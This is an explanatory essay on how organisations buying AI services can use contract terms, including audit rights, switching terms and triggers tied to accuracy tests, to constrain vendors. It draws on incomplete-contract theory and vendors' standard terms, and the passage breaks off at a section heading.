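# Contract terms that let buyers constrain AI vendors, and whether they hold up

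## How AI is bought and what the vendor's standard contract says

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence pay another company for access to a system rather than building their own, and a contract sets out what each side owes the other. A hospital may rent software that turns a doctor's dictation into notes, and a city may pay for a chatbot that answers residents' questions. The company that supplies the system, or access to it, is the vendor. The organisation that pays for and uses the system is the buyer, which laws often call the deployer.

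The buyer answers to its patients, residents or regulators for what the system does, but the vendor holds the system. The buyer's control therefore depends heavily on contract terms, such as a right to inspect the vendor's records or to be told before the vendor changes the software. Some buyers have no real alternative to renting. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that five of the cities could not develop AI of their own. The sample leans towards large cities, so smaller towns probably depend on vendors even more.

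### The chain of contracts

Several companies usually supply a finished AI product. A developer trains the model, the software that has learnt from data to produce text, transcriptions or predictions. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, supplies the data centres that run it. An integrator builds the model into a product for a particular trade and sells it to the buyer. Each company normally has contracts only with the companies next to it in this chain, and those companies can change their other contracts without asking it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, for years its exclusive cloud host, revised their contract in April 2026. It was at least the third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

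*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical hospital to show what this does to a buyer. The hospital uses a speech-to-text tool that writes into its electronic records. It is also trying out another company's model, which reads those records and flags patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The speech company releases an update that is better on average but worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The mistakes enter the records that the sepsis model reads, and doctors respond more slowly to some high-risk patients. Several hospitals let their sepsis contracts lapse, so the sepsis company loses customers because of an update from a firm it may not know exists.

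Hopkins and colleagues mention in passing that the speech company may itself have adapted its tool from another firm's model. If so, the fault could lie in that model, whose developer has no contract with the hospital. If the developer were OpenAI, the hospital would have no rights under OpenAI's business agreement, because the version published in May 2025 expressly denies any rights to third parties. The agreement also requires the speech company, as OpenAI's customer, to judge the accuracy of the output for itself and to indemnify OpenAI (pay its legal costs and any damages) when someone sues over the speech company's own application. The hospital might try a negligence suit, but the only contract it can enforce is the one with the speech company, which may be small.

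Standard contracts can pass both duties and service interruptions down the supply chain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses its *Commercial Terms of Service* as its standard business contract. The terms require a customer that builds a product to warn its users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. They also let Anthropic suspend a customer when one of Anthropic's suppliers cuts Anthropic off.

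Some buyers who go through a middleman still have a contract with the developer. Customers who used Claude through Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI, had to accept terms that Anthropic (2024) wrote for them. US agencies can order through a reseller, Carahsoft, but the federal edition of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* binds the agency and Anthropic directly. These buyers can hold the developer to some obligations, though the developer wrote the contract.

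### Ways of buying

The quickest way to buy AI is to click "I agree". Anthropic's terms take effect even without a click if the customer uses the service before consenting. In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, staff could acquire free or very cheap AI tools because the usual purchasing checks began only at a higher price. If an employee signs up for a consumer account, the organisation's work ends up under a contract written for private individuals. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) examines the terms of six generative AI services from the perspective of an EU consumer. All six disclaimed any assurance about quality, availability or suitability, for both paying and non-paying users.

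Larger customers sign an enterprise agreement. OpenAI's starts from the same published text and adds an order form with the price, the period and perhaps a minimum spend. Where OpenAI's documents conflict, the order form prevails. OpenAI's later changes to its general terms mostly do not affect an order form that both sides have signed, but a purchase through the automated ordering page lacks that protection. Conditions that a buyer prints on its own purchase order have no effect.

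AI also arrives as a new feature in software the buyer already rents. Hopkins and colleagues describe how Google built its AI tools into the business plans of Workspace, its office suite, in January 2025, for about $2 more per month and with no way to opt out. Such features fall under the existing licence. Tillipman (2026), in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, points out that an agency that wants a special term for the AI has to reopen the whole software deal, so the vendor's defaults usually stay.

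Public bodies buy AI under procurement rules, which cover competition, price thresholds and compulsory clauses. Most of these rules long predate AI and were written for goods of every kind. In the United States, an agency can buy the same product by several routes, and the route it chooses largely determines what it can ask for.

### How US federal routes allocate rights

Tillipman teaches government procurement law at George Washington University. Her account starts from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing.

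Agencies most often buy AI under Part 12 of the FAR, which covers products already on sale to the public. Under Part 12, an agency has little power to impose requirements beyond what is customary in the market. The vendor need not give the government wider rights than it gives other customers, and if it agrees to do so, it will often want more money. The starting point is therefore the vendor's standard terms, including its rules on acceptable use. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation blog goes further, arguing that Part 12 is a poor tool for making a vendor disclose training data, model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or audit logs. According to the post, an agency that uses AI to write regulations must be able to explain its reasoning under administrative law, so it generally cannot buy the underlying model under Part 12 and still comply.

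Agencies can also order from the schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office. GSA negotiates a master agreement, and agencies that order under it have limited authority to change its terms. Use of the schedule is likely to grow because, according to the law firm WSGR, a rewrite of Part 12 directs commercial purchases to existing government-wide sources, including the GSA schedule. The schedule gives agencies some minimum protection, because a GSA rule in the Federal Register (2018) lists clauses that are unenforceable even if the vendor's own agreement contains them.

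Part 15 of the FAR, which covers negotiated purchases, gives an agency the most room to write its own terms on use, data, transparency and governance. It is also slow and heavy on procedure, and Tillipman writes that agencies often avoid it for AI, though she gives no count of contracts to show how often. If she is right, federal law allows agencies to ask for better terms, but they mostly lack the time to negotiate them.

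The last route, the "other transaction" agreement, falls outside the FAR. Agencies use these agreements for research, prototypes and some production, and the terms are whatever the parties negotiate. In 2025 the Defense Department used them for deals of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Whether the agency secures broad rights or the vendor writes in restrictions depends on who needs the deal more.

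### What the standard terms contain

The business terms of Anthropic and OpenAI are a useful baseline because integrators build on them and agencies start from them. The table compares Anthropic's terms of late November 2026 with OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 and the edition of that agreement that GSA approved for federal customers on 30 April 2026. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, has since captured OpenAI's current public text, dated 1 January 2026. That text still contains the liability cap, the five-day exit window and the binding minimum spend described below.

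| | Anthropic | OpenAI, public | OpenAI, federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may change the terms | Anthropic, on 30 days' notice | OpenAI, on 30 days' notice if it judges the effect material | Material changes need both signatures |
| Who may change the service | No clause | OpenAI; the customer may leave after a material reduction | Material reductions need the government's consent |
| Grounds for the vendor to suspend | Risk to the service, suspected misuse, legal bar, materially higher cost, a supplier's cut-off | Legal requirement, breach of terms or policies, security emergency | Legal requirement, security emergency |
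| Promise about performance | None ("as is") | Service matches its documentation in all material respects | Same |
| Most the customer can recover | Fees of the past 12 months | Same | Same, with exceptions such as fraud and injury through negligence |
| What the customer may inspect | No clause | Latest independent security audit report, once a year | Same |

OpenAI's contract lets a customer leave after a cut in service, but only if the cut causes a material loss of functionality. An update like the one in the hospital example, better overall but worse for some doctors, would probably not qualify. The customer has five business days from OpenAI's notice to decide, and must then give thirty days' notice of its own. Leaving may also be expensive. Under the May 2025 text, any unpaid minimum spend is due immediately when the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it "for cause", and the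 text does not make clear whether a reduced service counts as cause. The federal edition omits the sentence on unpaid minimum spend.

Anthropic can suspend a customer's access on only a reasonable belief that one of the contract's grounds for suspension applies. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice and restore access, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses during the suspension. Anthropic may also end the contract without a reason on thirty days' notice. The customer may do so at any time, but this right is less useful to a hospital whose records system relies on the model than to someone trying it out.

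Anthropic promises buyers almost nothing about quality, warranting little more than its own authority to sign the contract. OpenAI promises more, but its service would be measured against documentation that OpenAI writes. Neither company warrants that the output is accurate. OpenAI's *Service Terms* exclude features on trial release from its warranties and indemnities.

Both companies exclude lost profits and other indirect losses with few exceptions, and Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a replacement service. The cap applies to the remaining losses, so a clinic that paid $60,000 over the past year can recover at most $60,000, however large the damage. The main exception is that both companies will defend a customer against a claim that the service infringes someone else's intellectual property, and the cap does not apply to that promise.

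The standard contracts are weakest on inspection. Anthropic points customers to a compliance site with security certificates and reports such as the SOC 2 Type II, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. OpenAI's yearly report also covers security. Buyers can learn from these documents how the vendor protects data, but almost nothing about how often the model is wrong. Anthropic's terms put the duty to answer questions on customers, who must cooperate when Anthropic asks about their use of the service.

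The federal edition shows what a strong buyer can get without AI-specific clauses. GSA removed compulsory arbitration and the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI, and OpenAI must keep performing during a dispute. According to the attached addendum, its changes were needed because parts of the standard agreement conflict with procurement law. Federal customers therefore gained protection against a sudden loss of service, which older law already provided, but gained nothing on inspection or accuracy.

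### How common such terms are

The most quoted figures come from Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, a post for CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology. She compared AI vendors with ordinary online software vendors, using data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts.

| Share of contracts or vendors | AI | Ordinary online software |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
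| Vendor caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Data rights beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

A third of the AI vendors also offered to cover intellectual property claims. These numbers deserve some caution because Mack refers to a "sampling" of AI contracts without saying how many. The "thousands" of agreements she mentions are IT contracts on TermScout's platform in general, and contracts that reach a rating company may not be typical. According to TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet)*, the company does not yet rate AI clauses because market practice is too unsettled to provide a benchmark.

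Liability caps are common in other software contracts too. Common Paper, which publishes template contracts, found in its own data that 99% of online software agreements set the cap as a multiple of fees, and 96% set it at one times fees. If Mack's sample is sound, AI contracts differ mainly in having weaker warranties and broader claims on customers' data. The two large developers offer better terms than her sample on both points. OpenAI gives the documentation warranty that 83% of the sampled contracts lacked, and neither company trains its models on business customers' content, except that OpenAI may do so if the customer agrees. A hospital that buys from a small integrator may well face worse terms than those in the first table.

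Buyers who want more than the standard contract offers have to negotiate it. With OpenAI, the negotiated terms belong in the order form, which overrides the other contract documents.

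## Why contracts leave gaps and who decides when they do

Even a buyer that negotiates its own order form cannot write a rule for everything that may happen during a three-year contract. A hospital can specify the price, the number of users and the permitted downtime, but not every way next year's speech model might mistranscribe a drug's name. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. They developed the theory with factories, prisons and start-ups in mind, and it fits AI fairly well, with a few exceptions.

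Much of the theory comes from Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for it. In his prize lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls that he and Sanford Grossman started work on it in 1983. Formal models at the time assumed complete contracts, in which the parties write down everything that could happen. Grossman and Hart asked who decides when a real contract leaves something out. They called this power the residual control right and concluded that it belongs to the owner. Whoever owns an asset may use it in any way that the contract, custom and the law do not forbid.

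### The power plant and the coal mine

Hart explains the idea with a power plant that builds next to a coal mine. The two companies sign a long-term contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal. But coal can contain many impurities, and nobody knows at the start which will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the important one. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to deliver it.

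The plant can offer to pay for cleaner coal, but the mine's owner can demand a high price because hauling coal from anywhere else would cost the plant a lot. This is hold-up, in which one side uses the other's dependence to get a better deal after the other has committed itself. The owner has this power because he decides which coal to dig when the contract doesn't specify.

A plant owner who expects this may avoid depending on a single supplier. The owner could build the plant between several mines and pay more for transport every year. The owner could also buy the mine, order its manager to dig low-ash coal, and replace her if she refused.

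Buying the mine has a drawback too. A manager who owned the mine could try out a money-saving idea and keep the profit. As an employee, she needs her boss's permission, and he can demand a share, so she has less reason to look for ideas. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to the prize, ownership should therefore go to the side that makes the most important investment a contract cannot cover. A contract can easily specify the plant's location, and the mine could pay the plant in advance for building nearby. Specifying that the plant must install a boiler that burns this particular coal well is much harder.

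Buying the mine also achieves little if only its current manager can run it. She can demand a huge raise before digging the cleaner coal, which leaves the plant about as exposed as it was before the purchase.

### The same problem in an AI contract

| Power plant and coal mine | Buyer and AI vendor |
|---|---|
| The mine | The model and the servers that run it |
| Building next to the mine | Connecting the tool to patient records and training staff on it |
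| A boiler that suits this mine's coal | Instructions, templates and checks that suit one model's habits |
| Ash content | Accuracy for certain accents, speed, or another quality that nobody specified |
| High-ash coal that the contract allows | A cheaper model under the same product name |
| Hauling coal from a distant mine | Moving to another vendor |
| Building halfway between several mines | Building software that works with several vendors' models |
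| Buying the mine | Running an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on the buyer's own machines |
| A manager whom nobody can replace | Engineers who work only for the vendor |

The vendor owns the model, so it decides whatever the contract leaves open, such as which version to run, when to retire it and how much computing power to use for each request. Contract terms can give a few of these decisions to the buyer. For example, the buyer might have the right to keep an old version for six months.

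One weakness of the analogy is that Grossman and Hart's model assumes both sides can see what the contract has left out. A plant that burns coal will notice the ash, but an AI buyer may not notice a change. The hospital in Hopkins and colleagues' example has no obvious way to find out that the update makes more mistakes with a few doctors.

The other difference favours the buyer. Only one company at a time can dig a seam of coal, whereas a vendor can copy a trained model at almost no cost. A buyer could hold a copy while the vendor kept its own and went on improving it, so shared control may weaken the vendor's incentives less than a sale weakens the mine manager's. Vendors that keep their models secret would still charge a lot for a copy, if they agreed to provide one. The copy also comes without the vendor's engineers, so clauses that let a buyer step in and run a failing service work only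 if other people can operate it.

### Quality that the contract does not describe

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, studied services whose quality is harder to measure than ash content, with private prisons as their main case. A provider can spend effort *e* on cutting costs and effort *i* on improving the service. The customer's benefit is B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i), and the provider's cost is C = C₀ − c(e). Cost cutting saves the provider c(e) but lowers quality, which reduces the customer's benefit by b(e), and the contract is vague enough that the provider can do this without breaching it.

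A private provider keeps all the savings from cutting costs, so it cuts until one more unit of effort saves only as much as it costs, where c′(e) = 1. The best stopping point for the provider and customer together is earlier, where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, because it also accounts for lost quality. By contrast, the provider invests too little in improvements, because it has to negotiate with the customer to get paid for them and, in the model, ends up with half the gain.

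Prison contracts in the United States cover food, hygiene, health care and education in some detail. According to Hart, they leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of staff, which lets a contractor save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards. He and his colleagues cited some evidence of more violence in private prisons, and in his lecture he cites a 2016 Justice Department report as further support.

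An AI vendor that moves customers to a smaller model also saves money on every request. OpenAI promises that its service will match its documentation, but that doesn't protect the buyer against lower accuracy if the documentation never stated an error rate. In theory, the buyer could pay the vendor to restore the quality, as the plant could pay for cleaner coal. But a vendor with thousands of customers on one shared model is unlikely to bargain with each clinic, so small buyers may do worse than the theory implies.

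Competition helps deter providers from cutting quality, since customers can leave. Hart thinks this may work fairly well for schools and hospitals but can hardly imagine it working for prisons. For AI, it depends on how expensive it is for buyers to leave a vendor.

In the model, the prison company and the government can also both see that quality has dropped, but neither can prove it to an outsider such as a judge, so the government cannot enforce a clause about it. Economists call a fact verifiable only if a party could prove it to a court.

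### Could a cleverer contract close the gap?

Some economists doubt that gaps in contracts need to matter this much. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Maskin and Tirole pointed out that the theory assumes parties can work out what a future hold-up will cost them. Such parties can forecast their payoffs even if they cannot forecast the events behind them. They could therefore write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know what has happened. The difficulty is getting both sides to tell the truth then, so Maskin and Tirole's contract would oblige them to play a game designed to elicit it.

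The mine example in Hart's lecture carries over to AI. Suppose the vendor has agreed to keep an old model running if the buyer covers the cost. Both sides know that the cost is 60, but no court could check it. The vendor announces 80. The buyer challenges the figure and names 60, and the vendor must pay a large fine to a third party. The vendor can then supply the service at 70, halfway between the two figures, or refuse. It accepts because it makes 10, which shows that its cost was never 80, and the buyer receives the fine. Had the true cost been 80, the vendor would have refused, and the buyer would have paid a fine for a false challenge. A vendor that foresees this announces 60 at the start.

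Hart and John Moore responded in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which the parties cannot promise never to renegotiate. If both sides can abandon the game partway through and agree on a new deal, the game no longer guarantees the right outcome in complex cases. Maskin and Tirole had already argued that their result survives renegotiation if the parties dislike risk even slightly. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012, as the Academy's paper recounts, that such games work well only under very strong assumptions about what each side knows about the other's knowledge. This objection is serious for AI because a buyer rarely knows what it costs a vendor to run a model.

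The third reply is Hart's own. He is uncomfortable with the assumptions his 1999 answer requires. He finds it more telling that he knows of no real contract containing such a game, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published the idea. He concludes that people who write contracts are not fully rational.

The dispute over incomplete contract theory is mostly about its foundations. Tirole (1999) saw a tension in assuming that parties are rational yet find contracts too costly to write in full. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, called the theory's conceptual results valuable but disputed their foundations. The Academy wrote in 2016 that the debate was "not yet settled".

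A practical lesson from Maskin and Tirole, even if nobody plays their games, is that a contract does not have to name the event that causes the trouble. The hospital cannot predict what an update will do, but it can agree with the vendor on a set of test recordings and a minimum score. Any update that does harm on those recordings will lower the score, whatever the technical reason.

In later work, Hart also warns about vague powers. He and Moore assume that a party who feels badly treated will do a worse job while staying within the contract, which they call shading. Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder tested this with students who played buyers and sellers. The seller's cost was usually 10 and sometimes 16. A buyer could either offer a fixed price of about 10, which meant no trade when the cost was 16, or reserve the right to choose a price between 10 and 16 later.

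Many buyers in the experiment chose the fixed price and earned more with it, although fully rational buyers would always keep the flexibility. Under the flexible contract buyers usually paid more than the minimum, yet many sellers still delivered poor quality, which cost them little and the buyer a lot. Sellers with a fixed price of 10 rarely did so, although they earned nothing. Students in a laboratory are very different from software companies, but the result suggests that a right to intervene "at the buyer's discretion" could cause more resentment than a right that depends on an event both sides accepted beforehand.

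### Control that passes on an agreed event

Finance has a well-developed version of such a right. Aghion and Patrick Bolton studied an entrepreneur with no money of her own and an investor who cares only about profit. The entrepreneur also values running the company her own way. If she always has control, she may sacrifice so much profit that the investor won't put money in. If the investor always has control, he may destroy something worth more to her than what he gains, and she cannot afford to pay him to stop.

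*An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* finds that, under some assumptions, the best contract makes control depend on how the business performs. The entrepreneur decides while it does well, and the investor takes over when it does badly. A later comment on the paper adds that this result needs a further condition. Ordinary loans work similarly. Lenders write in requirements such as a minimum profit, and the Academy's paper notes that these give them more control over a struggling company even before it goes bankrupt.

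Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) checked the idea against the terms of 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 young companies, mostly in the late 1990s. In 73% of the investments, some right or payment depended on later events. The share was 53% without terms that depended only on whether the founder stayed. In 18% of all investments, and in a quarter of first rounds, later events could decide who held the majority of votes.

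In one contract, the investors gained voting control if earnings before interest and taxes fell below an agreed amount. In another, they received three more board seats if the company's net worth dropped below a threshold, and in a third, they took over the board if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. If the company did very well, investors typically gave up most of their control. *Financial contracts and contingent control rights* (Vauhkonen, 2003) extended Aghion and Bolton's model to produce this pattern.

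Kaplan and Stromberg's evidence is limited to 14 firms they already had a relationship with, which were probably better than average. It shows what investors wrote into contracts, but shows little about what happened when someone tried to enforce a trigger. Kaplan and Stromberg only presume that investors could enforce one.

An AI contract could follow the same pattern. The vendor has good reasons to run one version for all its customers, and giving each buyer a say achieves little while the service works. If accuracy on the agreed recordings falls below 95% for two months in a row, the hospital might gain the right to return to the previous version. If the vendor fails to deliver an independent test report within thirty days, the hospital might gain the right to commission one at the vendor's expense. Like the nine-month deadline for a chief executive, this second trigger is one a court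 can apply just by checking dates.

Accuracy is harder to use as a trigger than earnings. Accountants calculate earnings under common rules, while the parties to an AI contract have to agree on a test, who runs it and what data it uses. Even a good test is only a proxy for what the buyer cares about. Yerramilli models investor control with a "high" or "low" result that the parties can observe but that is imperfectly related to the company's true condition. A trigger based on such a result will sometimes give the buyer control when nothing is wrong, and sometimes fail to do so when something is. A threshold for average accuracy would have missed the hospital's problem, since the average went up.

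### What a clause is worth

Suppose a buyer gets 10 of value from an AI service over the rest of the contract and pays 6, for a net gain of 4. A rival offers the same value at the same price, but switching costs 3, so a buyer that left would gain only 1. If the buyer cannot prove a breach, the vendor can let the service get worse by almost 3 and the buyer will still do better by staying. The vendor had no such power before the buyer connected its systems, because choosing the rival would have cost nothing extra. The 3 is a total, so if the buyer expects to stay for three years, the vendor can take about 1 a year.

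The contract now also includes a clause that pays the buyer 5 if it proves that the vendor degraded the service. A dispute costs the buyer 1, whether it wins or loses. The table shows what the clause is worth once the buyer knows that a breach has happened.

| Chance of proving the breach | Worth to the buyer (5 × chance − 1) | What the vendor expects to pay (5 × chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1 |
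| 30% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 3 | 4 |

The clause is worded the same in every row. At 30% it offsets only a sixth of the buyer's possible loss, and at 80% it offsets all of it. Below 20% a claim costs more than it returns on average, so a sensible buyer would not bring one.

If degrading the service saves the vendor no more than it costs the buyer, the vendor saves at most 3, and cheating stops being profitable once the chance of proof passes 60%. The clause can therefore deter the vendor at a lower chance of proof than it would need to fully compensate the buyer.

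Raising the payment is a poor way to make up for missing evidence. With a 30% chance of proof, the payment would have to exceed 13 before the clause was worth 3 to the buyer. That is more than twice the price of the whole contract, and the usual cap on liability, one year's fees, would rule it out. Lowering the cost of switching works without any proof. If moving cost 1 instead of 3, the buyer would leave if the vendor tried to take 1 or more. How much real buyers pay to move has to come from the evidence on ending contracts.

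### When the buyer decides how hard to look

The example treats the chance of proof as fixed, but in practice it depends on how open the vendor chooses to be and how closely the buyer chooses to watch. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) puts both choices into one model, which is theoretical and uses no data.

The players are a vendor, a buyer (called the "deployer") and a regulator who applies fixed penalties. The vendor moves first, choosing a level of auditability *t* (how easily others can examine the system) and a level of mitigation *e* (work to prevent harm). The buyer sees both, adopts the system if its auditability meets the minimum that procurement rules require, and then chooses a level of monitoring *m*. Harm occurs with probability q = max(θ − e, 0), where θ is the underlying risk. Usable evidence turns up with probability p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm),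 so auditability and monitoring both make evidence more likely, with diminishing returns.

If the buyer adopts the system, the two sides receive:

- Vendor: B − cost of auditability − cost of mitigation − λF · q · (p + Δ)
- Buyer: V − I − cost of monitoring − κ · q · (1 − p · δ/(1 + s))

B is the vendor's gain from the sale, and λF is the penalty when there is evidence of harm. Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits, which the vendor cannot restrict. V is the system's value to the buyer, I is the cost of installing it, and κ is the damage that harm does to the buyer.

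The term δ/(1 + s) matters most for contracts. A buyer with evidence can recover a share δ of its damage, reduced by the switching cost s. Burnat and Davidson call the result effective recourse. When δ is 1, a buyer with evidence recovers all of its damage if switching costs nothing, but only a tenth if the switching cost is 9. The reasoning is that a buyer that cannot credibly threaten to leave gets little from the vendor even when it is in the right.

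The buyer monitors until more monitoring would cost as much as it brings in, so high switching costs lead it to monitor less. The vendor anticipates this and provides only the minimum auditability, because anything more costs money and makes penalties more likely. It then decides how much mitigation to do based on how likely it is to be confronted with evidence. Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less mitigation than would be best for society.

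They work through three settings, with an underlying risk of 0.6, a minimum auditability of 0.2 and every other constant, including δ, at 1.

| Setting | Switching cost s | Effective recourse | Independent audit Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
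| Combined reform | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 lowers the chance of harm by about 27%. Adding independent audits eliminates the harm, so the buyer stops monitoring.

The name "combined reform" overstates portability's role. Burnat and Davidson's appendix shows that, with these numbers, an audit exposure of about 0.42 eliminates the harm at any switching cost, so the audit alone accounts for the result in the last row. An exposure of 1 is also very large, given that in the high lock-in setting the vendor's openness and the buyer's monitoring together produce an evidence probability of only 0.21.

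Burnat and Davidson describe the figures as illustrative rather than calibrated, so they indicate a direction but don't support a claim that portability reduces harm by a quarter. The model has one vendor, no competition and no repeat business. Its penalties come from a regulator, and a damages clause may work differently. The buyer in the model also knows from the start how much mitigation the vendor has done, and monitors only to obtain evidence. Most real buyers know less, which probably puts them in a weaker position.

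The distinction between auditability and independent audit is still useful for reading contracts. Documents that the vendor controls, such as the yearly security report OpenAI shares with customers, raise only *t*. That report satisfies a purchasing checklist, but OpenAI decides what it covers. An audit right would count towards Δ only if the auditor could choose the tests and get access without the vendor's permission. Burnat and Davidson add that an audit done mainly for show contributes very little.

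### Rights that nobody uses

Business people mostly do not go to court whenever it pays, though the parties described so far have behaved as if they did. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Business people often planned their deals incompletely and seldom used legal sanctions to settle disputes. Sanctions were frequently unnecessary and could do harm, so companies used them only when they expected the gains to outweigh the losses. Macaulay called the study preliminary and warned that his sample, which leaned towards makers of machinery, might be biased.

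Many of the companies did not know what they had agreed to. Ten of the twelve purchasing agents he interviewed said that the terms on the back of their order form often conflicted with those on the seller's reply. A clerk compared the goods and price on the front of the two forms and filed them, and the deal went ahead. OpenAI's rule on purchase orders settles such conflicts in the vendor's favour.

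Klein (2013), in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*, notes that Macaulay's article became the foundation of research on relational contracting, meaning promises that hold because both sides want to keep doing business. The economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy later stated the idea formally. A promise that no court could enforce will hold as long as the future value of the relationship is greater than what either side could gain by breaking its word once.

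In the earlier example, a vendor that takes 3 from the buyer now and thereby loses renewals worth 4 ends up worse off by 1. The threat of lost renewals protects some buyers more than others, though. Losing one clinic matters little to a large developer, and a clinic that would have to spend 3 on moving may well renew anyway. A government department or a large integrator has far more business to withhold.

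Formal rights still matter in such relationships because they settle what happens if goodwill runs out. Macaulay's definition of contract includes potential sanctions. A vendor may answer a buyer's complaints faster because the buyer has the right to leave, even if the buyer never uses it.

So how often buyers have used a clause is a poor measure of its value. Take the clause that pays 5. With an 80% chance of proof, the vendor expects to pay 4 for a saving of at most 3, so it leaves the service alone and the buyer never has a claim. With a 10% chance, the vendor can cheat freely, and the buyer still makes no claim because claiming would lose it 0.5 on average.

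### Four tests for a contract right

A better way to judge an unused right is to ask whether it would work if the buyer needed it. The theory suggests four questions.

Hart's models mostly assume that the buyer can see a breach. For an AI buyer, detection is often the weakest point, since the vendor can change the model without any visible sign. In the example, the clause is worth 3 for each breach the buyer notices, given an 80% chance of proving it. If the buyer notices only half of the breaches, the clause is worth an average of 1.5 per breach.

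Quality can be observable to the buyer without being verifiable, meaning provable to an arbitrator. For example, staff may be certain that transcriptions have become worse but have no evidence of it. Venture capital investors deal with this problem by choosing triggers that can be checked against accounts or a calendar. A buyer can do something similar by agreeing on a test in advance and keeping dated results from before and after each update.

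*Can the buyer use the right without the vendor's help?* Owning the mine doesn't help its new owner if only the old manager can run it. In Burnat and Davidson's model, evidence that passes through the vendor is worth much less than evidence from an independent auditor. An audit clause that requires the vendor to approve the auditor, the date and the data would fail this test, as would a right to take over the software if no outsider could operate it.

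*Can the buyer afford to use it?* The costs include lawyers, tests, staff time and sometimes a replacement service. If a dispute in the example cost 2 instead of 1, a buyer with a 30% chance of proving its case would lose 0.5 on average by claiming. Switching costs also matter, because a buyer that depends on the vendor to stay in business will hesitate to start a dispute.

Some rights do not require everything on the list. A buyer that may end the contract without giving a reason does not have to see or prove a breach, but it still needs the vendor to hand over its data in a usable form and has to pay for the move. A right to damages depends on all four, although a court can order the vendor to produce documents, which may help a buyer that could not gather the proof alone. On paper, a right to stop using the tool requires the least from the buyer, since a hospital can switch it off, but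 this is practical only if its doctors have another way to write their notes the next morning.

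## The right to audit and to be informed

A buyer needs evidence to enforce most contract rights, and in an AI contract the vendor usually holds it. An audit right lets the buyer inspect the vendor's records, systems or model, either directly or through someone it appoints. An information right obliges the vendor to hand over certain facts without an inspection. A claim for damages may fail without the evidence these rights produce, though the rights themselves neither compensate the buyer nor stop a bad service.

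### What an audit clause has to settle

A clause that says only that the buyer may "audit the vendor" does not settle questions such as who may inspect, what they may see and who pays. In practice the vendor decides them, because it controls the servers and the records.

The EU's own institutions signed a licence with Microsoft in 2018 that had weak audit terms and covered products used by more than 45,000 staff. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, examined the licence in *Outcome of own-initiative investigation into EU institutions’ use of Microsoft products* (2020). The audit terms the institutions had negotiated only repeated the legal requirement that a company processing data for someone else must allow audits. Microsoft's standard documents supplied the details. Microsoft would choose and pay outside auditors to check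 security at least once a year. If a customer asked for more, Microsoft promised to "promptly respond", which the EDPS pointed out it could do by refusing.

The table shows how a hospital might settle the same points, with illustrative wording.

| Question | Leaves the vendor in charge | Gives the buyer control |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | An auditor the vendor selects | The hospital, an auditor it appoints, or its regulator |
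| What may they see? | Security certificates | Version history, logs of the hospital's requests, the vendor's test results, contracts with subcontractors |
| How much notice? | A date the vendor agrees to | 30 days for a yearly audit, 5 days after a serious incident |
| Who pays? | The hospital | The hospital, unless the audit finds a material breach |
| What follows a bad finding? | The vendor considers the findings | A deadline for repair, then a refund or the right to leave |

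Logs of the hospital's own requests are the easiest records to ask for, because they contain nobody else's data. Vendors most resist giving access to the model and its training data. Public buyers in Britain often ask for more than technical records. A sample clause in Law Insider's *RECORDS, AUDIT ACCESS AND OPEN BOOK DATA Clause* lets the customer read the supplier's internal accounts for the contract and review its quality management.

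An inspection is of little use if the buyer can't act on the result. Under the 2018 licence, an EU institution that objected to one of Microsoft's new subcontractors could only cancel the service, or the whole suite if the service was part of one. The EDPS doubted that institutions had a realistic alternative.

### Three ways to check an AI system

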